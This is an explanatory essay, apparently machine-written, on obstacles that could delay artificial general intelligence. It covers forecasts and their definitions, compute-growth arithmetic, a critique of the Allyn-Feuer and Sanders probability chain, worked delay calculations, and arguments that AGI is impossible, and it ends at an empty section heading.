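# What Could Delay Artificial General Intelligence: War, Physical Limits, Missing Science and Other Obstacles

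## What would count as a delay, and a delay from what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AGI has gone over the past decade from far-fetched speculation to something that many of the largest AI companies hope to build within the next ten years. Today's systems already do things that few people can. They have found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

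Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls that premature (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, says AI still lacks the ability to learn from new experience after training, reliable memory over long tasks, and reasoning that does not fail on simple steps (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

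Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A timeline usually gives probabilities for a range of years, but people tend to quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An obstacle is anything that makes AGI arrive later than it would if present trends continued, and the delay is the gap between the two dates. The size of any delay therefore depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades, partly because they define AGI differently.

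### Which AGI?

Legg uses two thresholds for AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His forecast date for AGI therefore shifts by several years depending on which threshold is used.

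Hassabis set an even stricter standard at Davos in January 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, quotes him in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis asked for a system that could come up with general relativity, found a new genre of art as Picasso did, and control a body as well as an athlete does. The requirement for physical control brings in robotics, which a definition based on cognitive work leaves out.

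The widest gap comes from a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The respondents' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues read the later date as requiring deployment across the economy as well as capability. But 69 years is a long time for businesses to adopt a machine that beats people at everything, and it seems likelier that many respondents reacted to the wording. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

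Adoption should have its own timeline, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and then even odds that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after reaching that point. Slow regulators and cautious employers can lengthen that second period without delaying AGI.

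Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is unclear how anyone will score this prediction.

### What progress runs on

AI companies need chips, electricity to run them, data for their systems to learn from, better methods, researchers to find those methods, and money, which buys most of the rest. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Scaling means improving AI systems by using more compute, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods.

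Genewein and colleagues split recent growth into three factors, two of which concern hardware. Better hardware has raised the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and investment in hardware has grown by roughly 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these two rates give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

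The remaining factor is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In 2012, the program AlexNet set the standard for recognising objects in photographs. The FLOP needed to match it have since fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements.

A method that needs a third of the compute is worth as much as three times the hardware. That is the idea behind effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The yearly growth rate is then

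1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that pace effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. All three numbers are uncertain, hardware probably least. Another estimate they cite puts the gain from methods at six times a year, which would double the total.

The multiplication gives a rough idea of how much an obstacle could matter. Suppose investors stopped increasing their spending, but chips and methods kept improving as before. Growth would drop from 11.25-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take a little over four and a half years instead of just under three. The delay would probably be longer than this, because researchers need compute to test new methods. One reason Alexander gives for why AGI might come late is that progress in methods may depend on compute more than people expect.

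Effective compute is also only an input. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces steady and fairly slow progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively how ability scales with effective compute.

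They do name AI that speeds up AI research as one thing that could push the curve upwards. This has started to happen. Four staff of the research group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models. But Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on commercial grounds, so hardly anyone outside can check the figure.

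### Where the forecasts stood at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small organisation best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts a lot in response to the METR figure. It published new estimates five days after METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a rather stricter standard than AGI as defined above. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

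The group bases its 2027 date for the automated researcher on several estimates. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them as an exponential gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of that model gave a less than 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. METR's estimate is therefore a large surprise from one measurement, and METR itself would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

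The group's forecasts had been moving the other way the year before, and news coverage muddled the story. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its own record, in which AGI means TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
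| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the group's old mode, or most likely year, with new figures based on medians. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode falls well before the median, so the comparison exaggerated the shift to later dates. Some of the papers also wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. By April 2026 the medians had moved earlier again by about a year and a half, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

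Other well-informed people have slightly longer timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. CNA reported that in September Legg still stood by a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. In January 2026 Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years. In the spring he said "2030 plus or minus a year", and most recently he said 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide attributes part of that shift to progress in autonomous agents. Marcus shares Hassabis's January definition of AGI and still accepts the January reasoning that it will not arrive this decade.

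The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gives a median of 2050, far later than any of these. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel was asked how likely it is that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if they do, in what year. So 2050 is a forecast of when experts will agree, which could be after AGI arrives. Lee gives the panel's definition of AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. That is strict, but hardly stricter than TED-AI, and it cannot explain a gap of twenty years. The panel answered in April and May, before the METR report, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts of the past year and a half have proved too slow.

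In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the one company METR studied, so Naam's and METR's findings may both be right.

An AGI that arrived in 2040 would be more than a decade late by Legg's reckoning and a decade early by the panel's.

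### What the forecasters assume away

Most of these dates come with a condition that people tend to omit when quoting them. Legg's forecast dates from a 2011 blog post. When Legg repeated it in 2023, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* that the reasoning behind it held unless something crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

Grace and colleagues told the researchers in their survey to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had done in an earlier survey of experts. A respondent who expects a world war within twenty years should therefore give the same answer as one who thinks war impossible. If the researchers see any real chance of a disruption, the year by which they actually give such machines a 50% chance of existing is later than 2047, but the survey doesn't measure how much later.

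In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if work goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members had not settled the matter, and some had left out the possibility of a government slowdown, although the group's supplementary notes implied that the numbers allowed for one. The medians in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the newest ones. The November update words the condition as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, but its headline dates apply only if no such pause happens.

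The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to give a year on the assumption that AGI is recognised before 2100, so the answers exclude every future in which that happens later or never. If a panellist thinks recognition before 2100 is 80% likely and gives 2050 as the median, that person's overall probability of recognition by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%.

An exception is a 2023 estimate by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who assigned separate probabilities to regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression and multiplied them into the result.

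Forecasts that leave out disruptions are a good baseline for measuring a delay, but they are less good as predictions of when AGI will arrive, which is how readers often take them. Forecasts usually account for technical trouble already. Alexander's later dates, for example, allow for a compute shortage around 2028 and for AI that never learns properly on the job. Adding ten years to the 2034 median for missing science would therefore count some of the same worry twice. Adding time for wars and bans is more reasonable, because the forecasts mostly leave them out.

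### Permanent, slowing and interrupting obstacles

A permanent obstacle, such as a law of nature that rules AGI out or a proof that no feasible procedure can produce it, would not be a delay that can be measured in years. Forecasters would express it as a probability that AGI never arrives, which can rise from 2% to 10% without much change in the median arrival date.

Slowing obstacles lower one of the growth rates, for example if electricity runs short, investors stop raising their spending, or researchers find fewer improvements. The length of the delay depends on how far away AGI is. With the figures above, an end to growth in spending adds under two years if AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute, and twice that if it needs a million times more. Someone who believes the 2027 forecasts therefore has little reason to worry about these obstacles, while on the panel's view they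 have more than two decades to slow progress.

An interruption stops all or most of the work for a time. A blockade, a world war or an international agreement to halt could cause one. The delay is roughly the length of the stop plus the time needed to rebuild, minus the time saved by any progress made meanwhile, since people can keep improving methods on the chips they already have. An interruption delays AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives, so one in 2035 would have no effect on an arrival in 2029. The same event can both interrupt work and slow it. If a war destroyed chip factories, laboratories might resume work within months but still face years of scarce hardware.

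## How can the effect of an obstacle be calculated?

The fullest published attempt to put numbers on these obstacles is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy and estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, while the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

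### Ten probabilities and their product

One method is to list everything that has to go right, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities.

| Step | Chance by 2043, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
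| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in bulk | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail the work | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail the work | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail the work | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and those of the five "derailment" steps to about 38%. The technical steps therefore reduce the overall probability more than ninetyfold, and the derailments reduce it less than threefold. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been certain that no war, ban, pandemic or depression would interfere, their estimate would have been about 1.1%.

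The lowest number, 16%, depends on their estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The 46% is an average over seven equally likely guesses at how much hardware AGI will need. They think industry would almost certainly be able to supply 100,000 silicon wafers and one large power plant, but almost certainly not a billion wafers and 10,000 plants.

The paper calculates most of its derailment figures by multiplying the chance that an event happens by the chance that it would push AGI past the deadline. For war, it estimates these at 40% and 75%, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. It counts one depression that slowed technology in about two hundred years of American history, or roughly a 10% chance in twenty years, and assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives 5%. Natural and engineered pandemics get 5% each. The figures for regulation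 and for AI-caused delay (an early, expensive AGI might advise people to slow down) are guesses, as the paper acknowledges.

The estimate also depends heavily on their definition. "Transformative" AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour to run would not count. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, the steps about robots, running costs and mass production mostly no longer apply. Keeping only the two software steps and the five derailments gives about 9%, which is still low but more than twenty times the headline estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't give that figure, though they expect lesser forms of AGI to be much more likely by 2043.

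The software estimates are also dated. The 2023 paper cited GPT-4's limited ability to plan or reflect as a weakness, but AI agents now carry out software projects that last weeks. Even so, raising both software steps to 100% lifts the overall probability to only 1.7%, and removing all the derailments as well lifts it to 4.4%. It stays low because of the estimates for the price of computation, for robots and for factories.

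### Objections to the multiplication

A commenter on the paper's forum post objected to the order of its steps. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline. That would leave almost no time afterwards for a war or pandemic to derail anything, yet the paper gives derailment a 62% chance.

Sanders replied that the derailments come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have been on track. The commenter had anticipated this answer and thought it inconsistent with the paper's reasoning, because the authors often argue that war and regulation become more likely once AGI exists. Sanders answered that ordinary AGI would arrive well before transformative AGI, so governments could react to ordinary AGI before companies had the transformative kind.

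This mostly fixes the logic, but two of the numbers still look too pessimistic. A world that had already expanded chip production enormously would depend much less on Taiwan than ours does, and Sanders conceded that the estimate may have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories. Heavy regulation would slow the work on algorithms and hardware, so if that work has succeeded on time, heavy regulation probably didn't happen. Correcting these numbers can't change the total much, since removing the derailments altogether only brings it to 1.1%.

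The same commenter's other objection has more effect. The paper has five ways for events to go unexpectedly badly and none for them to go unexpectedly well. The commenter called the missing events "rerailments" and suggested three: an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods the field with money. At 5% each, the chance of at least one is

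1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

and the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 rises from 0.4% to about 14%.

That calculation is too generous. It assumes that any one of these events is enough to meet the deadline, however far behind the work was. If the paper's estimates for the technical steps are right, most futures miss 2043 by decades. The commenter admitted this. But even at 1% each, the three events raise the total to about 3%, roughly eight times the original figure. When the starting figure is this small, almost any neglected route to success will outweigh it. Sanders agreed that including such events gives "much higher numbers" and called it very reasonable to do so.

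Some events could also either delay AGI or speed it up. Another commenter saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely. A table with a row for "war does not derail the work" but none for "war speeds it up" leaves out that possibility.

Critics also object more generally that multiplying many stages can make nearly anything look improbable, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves give an example of the fallacy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and should be given better than even odds at the sixth.

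The steps may also compensate for each other, since better algorithms need fewer chips and cheap chips can make up for clumsy algorithms. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives one in thirty-two, when the correct answer is one in two.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They write that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds, and they defend theirs on two grounds. The steps are generic, so they don't rule out unfamiliar routes to AGI. The probabilities are also conditional, so the estimate for chips and power would have been much lower than 46% without the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Sanders himself criticised another essay in the same contest for treating its stages as independent.

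As a further check, they ran the same framework for 2100 and got 41%. This shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the numbers for 2043 are properly conditional, because by 2100 most of the steps are close to certain.

The five derailment steps multiply to 72% in the 2100 version, against 38% for 2043. The figure is higher, even though wars and depressions have almost sixty more years in which to happen, because people would also have more time to recover. Both figures concern only whether AGI misses a date, so a one-year delay counts the same as a thirty-year delay if both push it past that date. Estimating the length of a delay takes other calculations. The three that follow are illustrations with simple assumptions, not forecasts.

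### Which comes first, AGI or the war?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI comes by 2043, it will most likely come in the last five years of the period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. Calculating the size of that reduction is a standard competing-hazards problem.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose a war serious enough to disrupt AI research has a hazard rate of 2% a year. (The authors' 40% chance of severe war by 2042 works out at about 2.5%.) Suppose also that AGI has a constant hazard rate of its own. If the median wait for AGI is *m* years, that rate is ln 2 / *m*, or 0.693 / *m*. The chance that the war comes first is the war's share of the two rates:

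0.02 / (0.02 + 0.693 / *m*).

If the median wait for AGI is 3 years, its arrival rate is 23% a year and the war comes first about 8% of the time. If the median wait is 20 years, the rate is 3.5% a year and the war comes first about 37% of the time. So two people who agree about the danger of war can differ more than fourfold on how likely it is to delay AGI.

If such a war would delay AGI by five years, the average delay is the chance of the war multiplied by five years, which is about five months on the short timeline and nearly two years on the long one. This average hides what people care about, since in most futures there is no delay.

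A constant rate for AGI is a crude assumption, because it gives AGI the same chance of arriving next year as in any later year, and hardly any forecaster believes that. But the result doesn't depend much on this assumption. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 3 years, the chance of a war before then would be 6%, and for exactly 20 years it would be 33%.

The assumption that the two rates are independent is more doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war to become more likely as AGI approaches, because a rival power might believe its economy and army are about to become worthless. If the approach of AGI raised the hazard of war to 5% a year, the figure for the 3-year wait would rise from 8% to 18%.

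The calculation also works for several dangers at once if their rates are added together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the chance of at least one of five "once a century" events occurring within 20 years is about 63%. Over 3 years, the chance is only 14%.

### What does slower growth cost?

Many forecasters extend a trend instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, uses a simple model to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. The model takes the factor by which AI speeds up programming today (about two), subtracts one, and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. A model of this type can represent an obstacle only as a lower growth rate.

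The delay then follows from one formula. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a thousandfold rise takes

ln 1000 / ln *g* years.

With the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware, investment and methods, the results are:

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold rise | Years to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, hardware and methods | 11.25 times | 2.9 | 5.7 |
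| Hardware and methods | 4.5 times | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Methods only | 3 times | 6.3 | 12.6 |

By these figures, if computing power stopped growing, AI developers would still reach a thousandfold gain only three and a half years late. That is hard to believe, because developers also need computing power to find better methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if compute for experiments is the only thing that limits the search for methods. They write algorithmic efficiency as *A* and experimental compute as *E*, and borrow an equation from the economics of ideas:

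d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of methods.

They apply this to METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On those projections, agents would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. If agents must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it would come after compute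 growth slows.

The same assumption changes the table above considerably. Compute has been growing 3.75-fold a year and methods have been improving 3-fold, which makes λ/β about 0.83. If investment stops growing, compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, and improvement in methods eventually slows to 1.4-fold. Effective compute then grows 2.1-fold a year, so a thousandfold rise takes 9.3 years and a millionfold rise takes 18.6. The millionfold rise is delayed by 13 years, compared with 3.5 in the simpler calculation. The actual delay would be somewhat shorter, because improvement in methods would not slow down at once.

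How far to trust this calculation depends on whether compute is the only limit. Whitfill and colleagues offer modest evidence from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods at several sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate across about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. That supports their link between compute and ability, but doesn't do much to show whether researchers could find better methods without more compute. In an appendix, they also count researchers' labour as a contributor, which weakens the link to compute unless labour growth slows too.

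Their main model also assumes there is no runaway in which AI researchers improve AI without needing more hardware. METR's finding that AI models have roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic suggests that labour does matter, at least when machines supply it. The true delay is therefore probably longer than the simple table gives, but shorter than in the version that ties methods entirely to compute.

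### What would it mean if 2036 arrived without AGI?

As time passes, people will also learn which obstacles are real. They can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation. To do this, they multiply its prior probability by the probability of what happened if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose someone today holds the views in the first two columns of numbers below. These numbers are invented for the example, except for 18%, which is the chance of war over ten years if the chance each year is 2%. The explanations are mutually exclusive.

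| Explanation | Probability today | Chance of no AGI by 2036 if true | Probability in 2036 without AGI | The same, if there was no war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious obstacle | 50% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| A missing scientific ingredient | 20% | 70% | 38% | 54% |
| A shortage of chips, power or money | 10% | 50% | 14% | 19% |
| A disrupting war | 18% | 60% | 29% | – |
| A permanent barrier | 2% | 100% | 5% | 8% |

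At first, this person thinks there will probably be either no serious obstacle or a war. After ten years without AGI, missing science becomes the most likely explanation. The last column shows why some obstacles are more informative than others. In 2036, people will know directly whether there was a war. If there wasn't one, its probability is divided among the other explanations, and missing science rises above one half. A chip shortage would be nearly as easy to observe. If that hadn't happened either, the probability of missing science would rise to 67%.

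How much someone learns from reaching 2036 without AGI depends on when they expected it. For someone who is sure that AGI will come by 2028 unless something blocks it, the 10% in the first row should be much smaller, and its absence in 2036 would nearly rule out "no serious obstacle". For someone who expects AGI around 2050 even if everything goes well, its absence in 2036 is roughly what they would expect under every explanation, so the probabilities hardly change.

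The probability of a permanent barrier rises by the largest factor, because only that explanation made the outcome certain. It still reaches only 8%, because a missing ingredient explains the same ten years almost as well and was ten times as likely at the start.

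## Could AGI be impossible, or provably out of reach?

The 2% for a permanent barrier in the last example was a made-up starting point. Whether a real forecaster should go higher depends on a few arguments that nobody can build AGI, or that no practical method could produce it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by what they rule out. Human-level language might be uncomputable, so that no program could produce it however long it ran. It might be computable but intractable, so that the computation would take far too long to be practical. Or a workable program might exist that no machine could learn from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that many objections that sound like claims about what machines can never do are claims about learning.

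### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if those rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, one can write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system would end up contradicting itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

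The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates people from machines. He reasoned that a computer running a program is equivalent to a formal system, so there is a sentence that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas described the argument as a contest. Someone proposes a machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas asks whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and can also prove that 2 and 2 make 5. If it can't, Lucas can still see that the sentence is true, which the machine cannot do. Adding the sentence as a new axiom doesn't help because, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains, the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

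The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any method they could know to be sound (that is, to prove only true statements). *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) includes the key passage of a subtler version. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is exactly some formal system F, and call F together with the assumption "I am F" the system F′. The mathematician trusts their own reasoning, so they conclude that F′ is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But they reasoned from "I am F", so F′ should also be able to prove that sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Penrose infers that the mathematician is not F.

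Both versions require people to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that if a system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and a computer can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician also has to know that the system is consistent. A mathematician may reasonably claim to know this about the axioms of arithmetic, but the claim is much less reasonable for a system that captures everything a person would ever accept as a proof, because such a system would be enormously complicated and nobody has ever seen one written down.

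Lucas refuses to take a machine seriously as a model of the mind unless its proposer vouches for its consistency. But people contradict themselves. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. An accurate model of Frege would have contained the same contradiction.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports that Alan Turing had already suggested getting around Gödel's theorem by giving up consistency. The paper objects that people correct their mistakes, so the human knowledge that remains after all corrections should be consistent. That may be true of mathematics in the very long run, but nobody today knows which statements will survive, so nobody can use that future consistency to prove more than a machine can. The paper also mentions the philosopher Peter Koellner,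 who thinks Penrose's argument probably fails on logical grounds even if human reasoning is sound.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas and Penrose. He concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems no person could ever solve. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a review of the whole debate, traces the case against machines to misreadings of the theorem.

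Even if Lucas were right, AGI would still be possible under the definition used here, since hardly any cognitive work consists of proving one's own Gödel sentence. Penrose's broader theory would matter more. He suspects that understanding depends on physics no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function. If so, computers might fall short in all kinds of ordinary thinking. But the difference was supposed to show most clearly in mathematical discovery, and AI now does a good deal of that.

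### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claimed in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defended the claim against its critics. Both are materialists and accept that the mind is physical. They argue that intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partly and roughly. Because they hold that computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can reproduce what people do. In their view, faster hardware won't help because it can't supply the missing model.

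The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. To show how this can fail, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. But anyone who keeps playing wins about as often as they lose, and one win plus one loss multiplies their wealth by

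1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9,

which is a loss of about 5% a round. If a huge number of players start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

Machine learning relies on averages too. Training selects the model with the lowest average error on a sample of past data, and a low error on that sample guarantees a low error later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think that the distribution of situations in human life is always changing, and that training data therefore can never represent the situations a machine will face.

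The gamble is an odd example because it is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic model it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it does not carry over to real complex systems. But non-ergodicity alone then can't make a system impossible to model, so the argument depends on their further claim that complex systems lack stable patterns to learn. A learner can also cope without a guarantee that the future will resemble its limited past, as people do. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and they define intelligence as the ability to respond well to such unfamiliar situations without preparation. So at least one kind of physical object, a person, can do this, and a changing world can't by itself explain why a machine couldn't.

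They argue that engineers would need a model of the brain and cannot get one. An exact simulation would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. This is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but AI companies aren't trying to do that. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs improve. Engineers don't need equations for the resulting behaviour, just as evolution produced brains without a model of them.

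Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, only an implicit one, and captures just part of what people do, such as mostly correct grammar. They think the whole system is necessary, because drugs and psychiatric illness impair thinking when only part of the brain goes wrong. But the fact that damaged brains work badly is weak evidence that a different design needs all the same parts. How much a network can capture is an empirical question. Landgrebe and Smith do have a point about a common opposing argument, which relies on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists, and training might never find it.

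They also object that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life and could not predict an open world. But a person also lives only one path and cannot predict an open world. A computer that did exactly what a competent engineer would have done would be as useful as that engineer.

### Can test scores settle it?

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the paper on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare AI models. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Comparable models scored above 70% on this test and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses non-public code, though Landgrebe and Smith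 note that its tasks are also harder. They conclude only that a bad test can't show that an ability exists, not that the ability is missing.

This criticism doesn't apply to AI's mathematical work in 2026. AI has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about how much faster quantum computers can be, and Genewein and colleagues include the proof in a list of recent AI results. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail when a test demands material absent from their training data, but this problem had no published solution for the model to memorise. They also complain that AI can get by on a confident style in evaluations. The model could not have done so here, because a version of the proof exists in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

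They could still answer that mathematics has fixed rules, while conversation and practical skill do not. That position would be reasonable but much narrower, and the two kinds of task would be hard to separate. Large software projects, for example, have fixed rules but are also shaped by accidents and other people's intentions. The same list includes AI agents that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

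### A proof that learning from people is intractable

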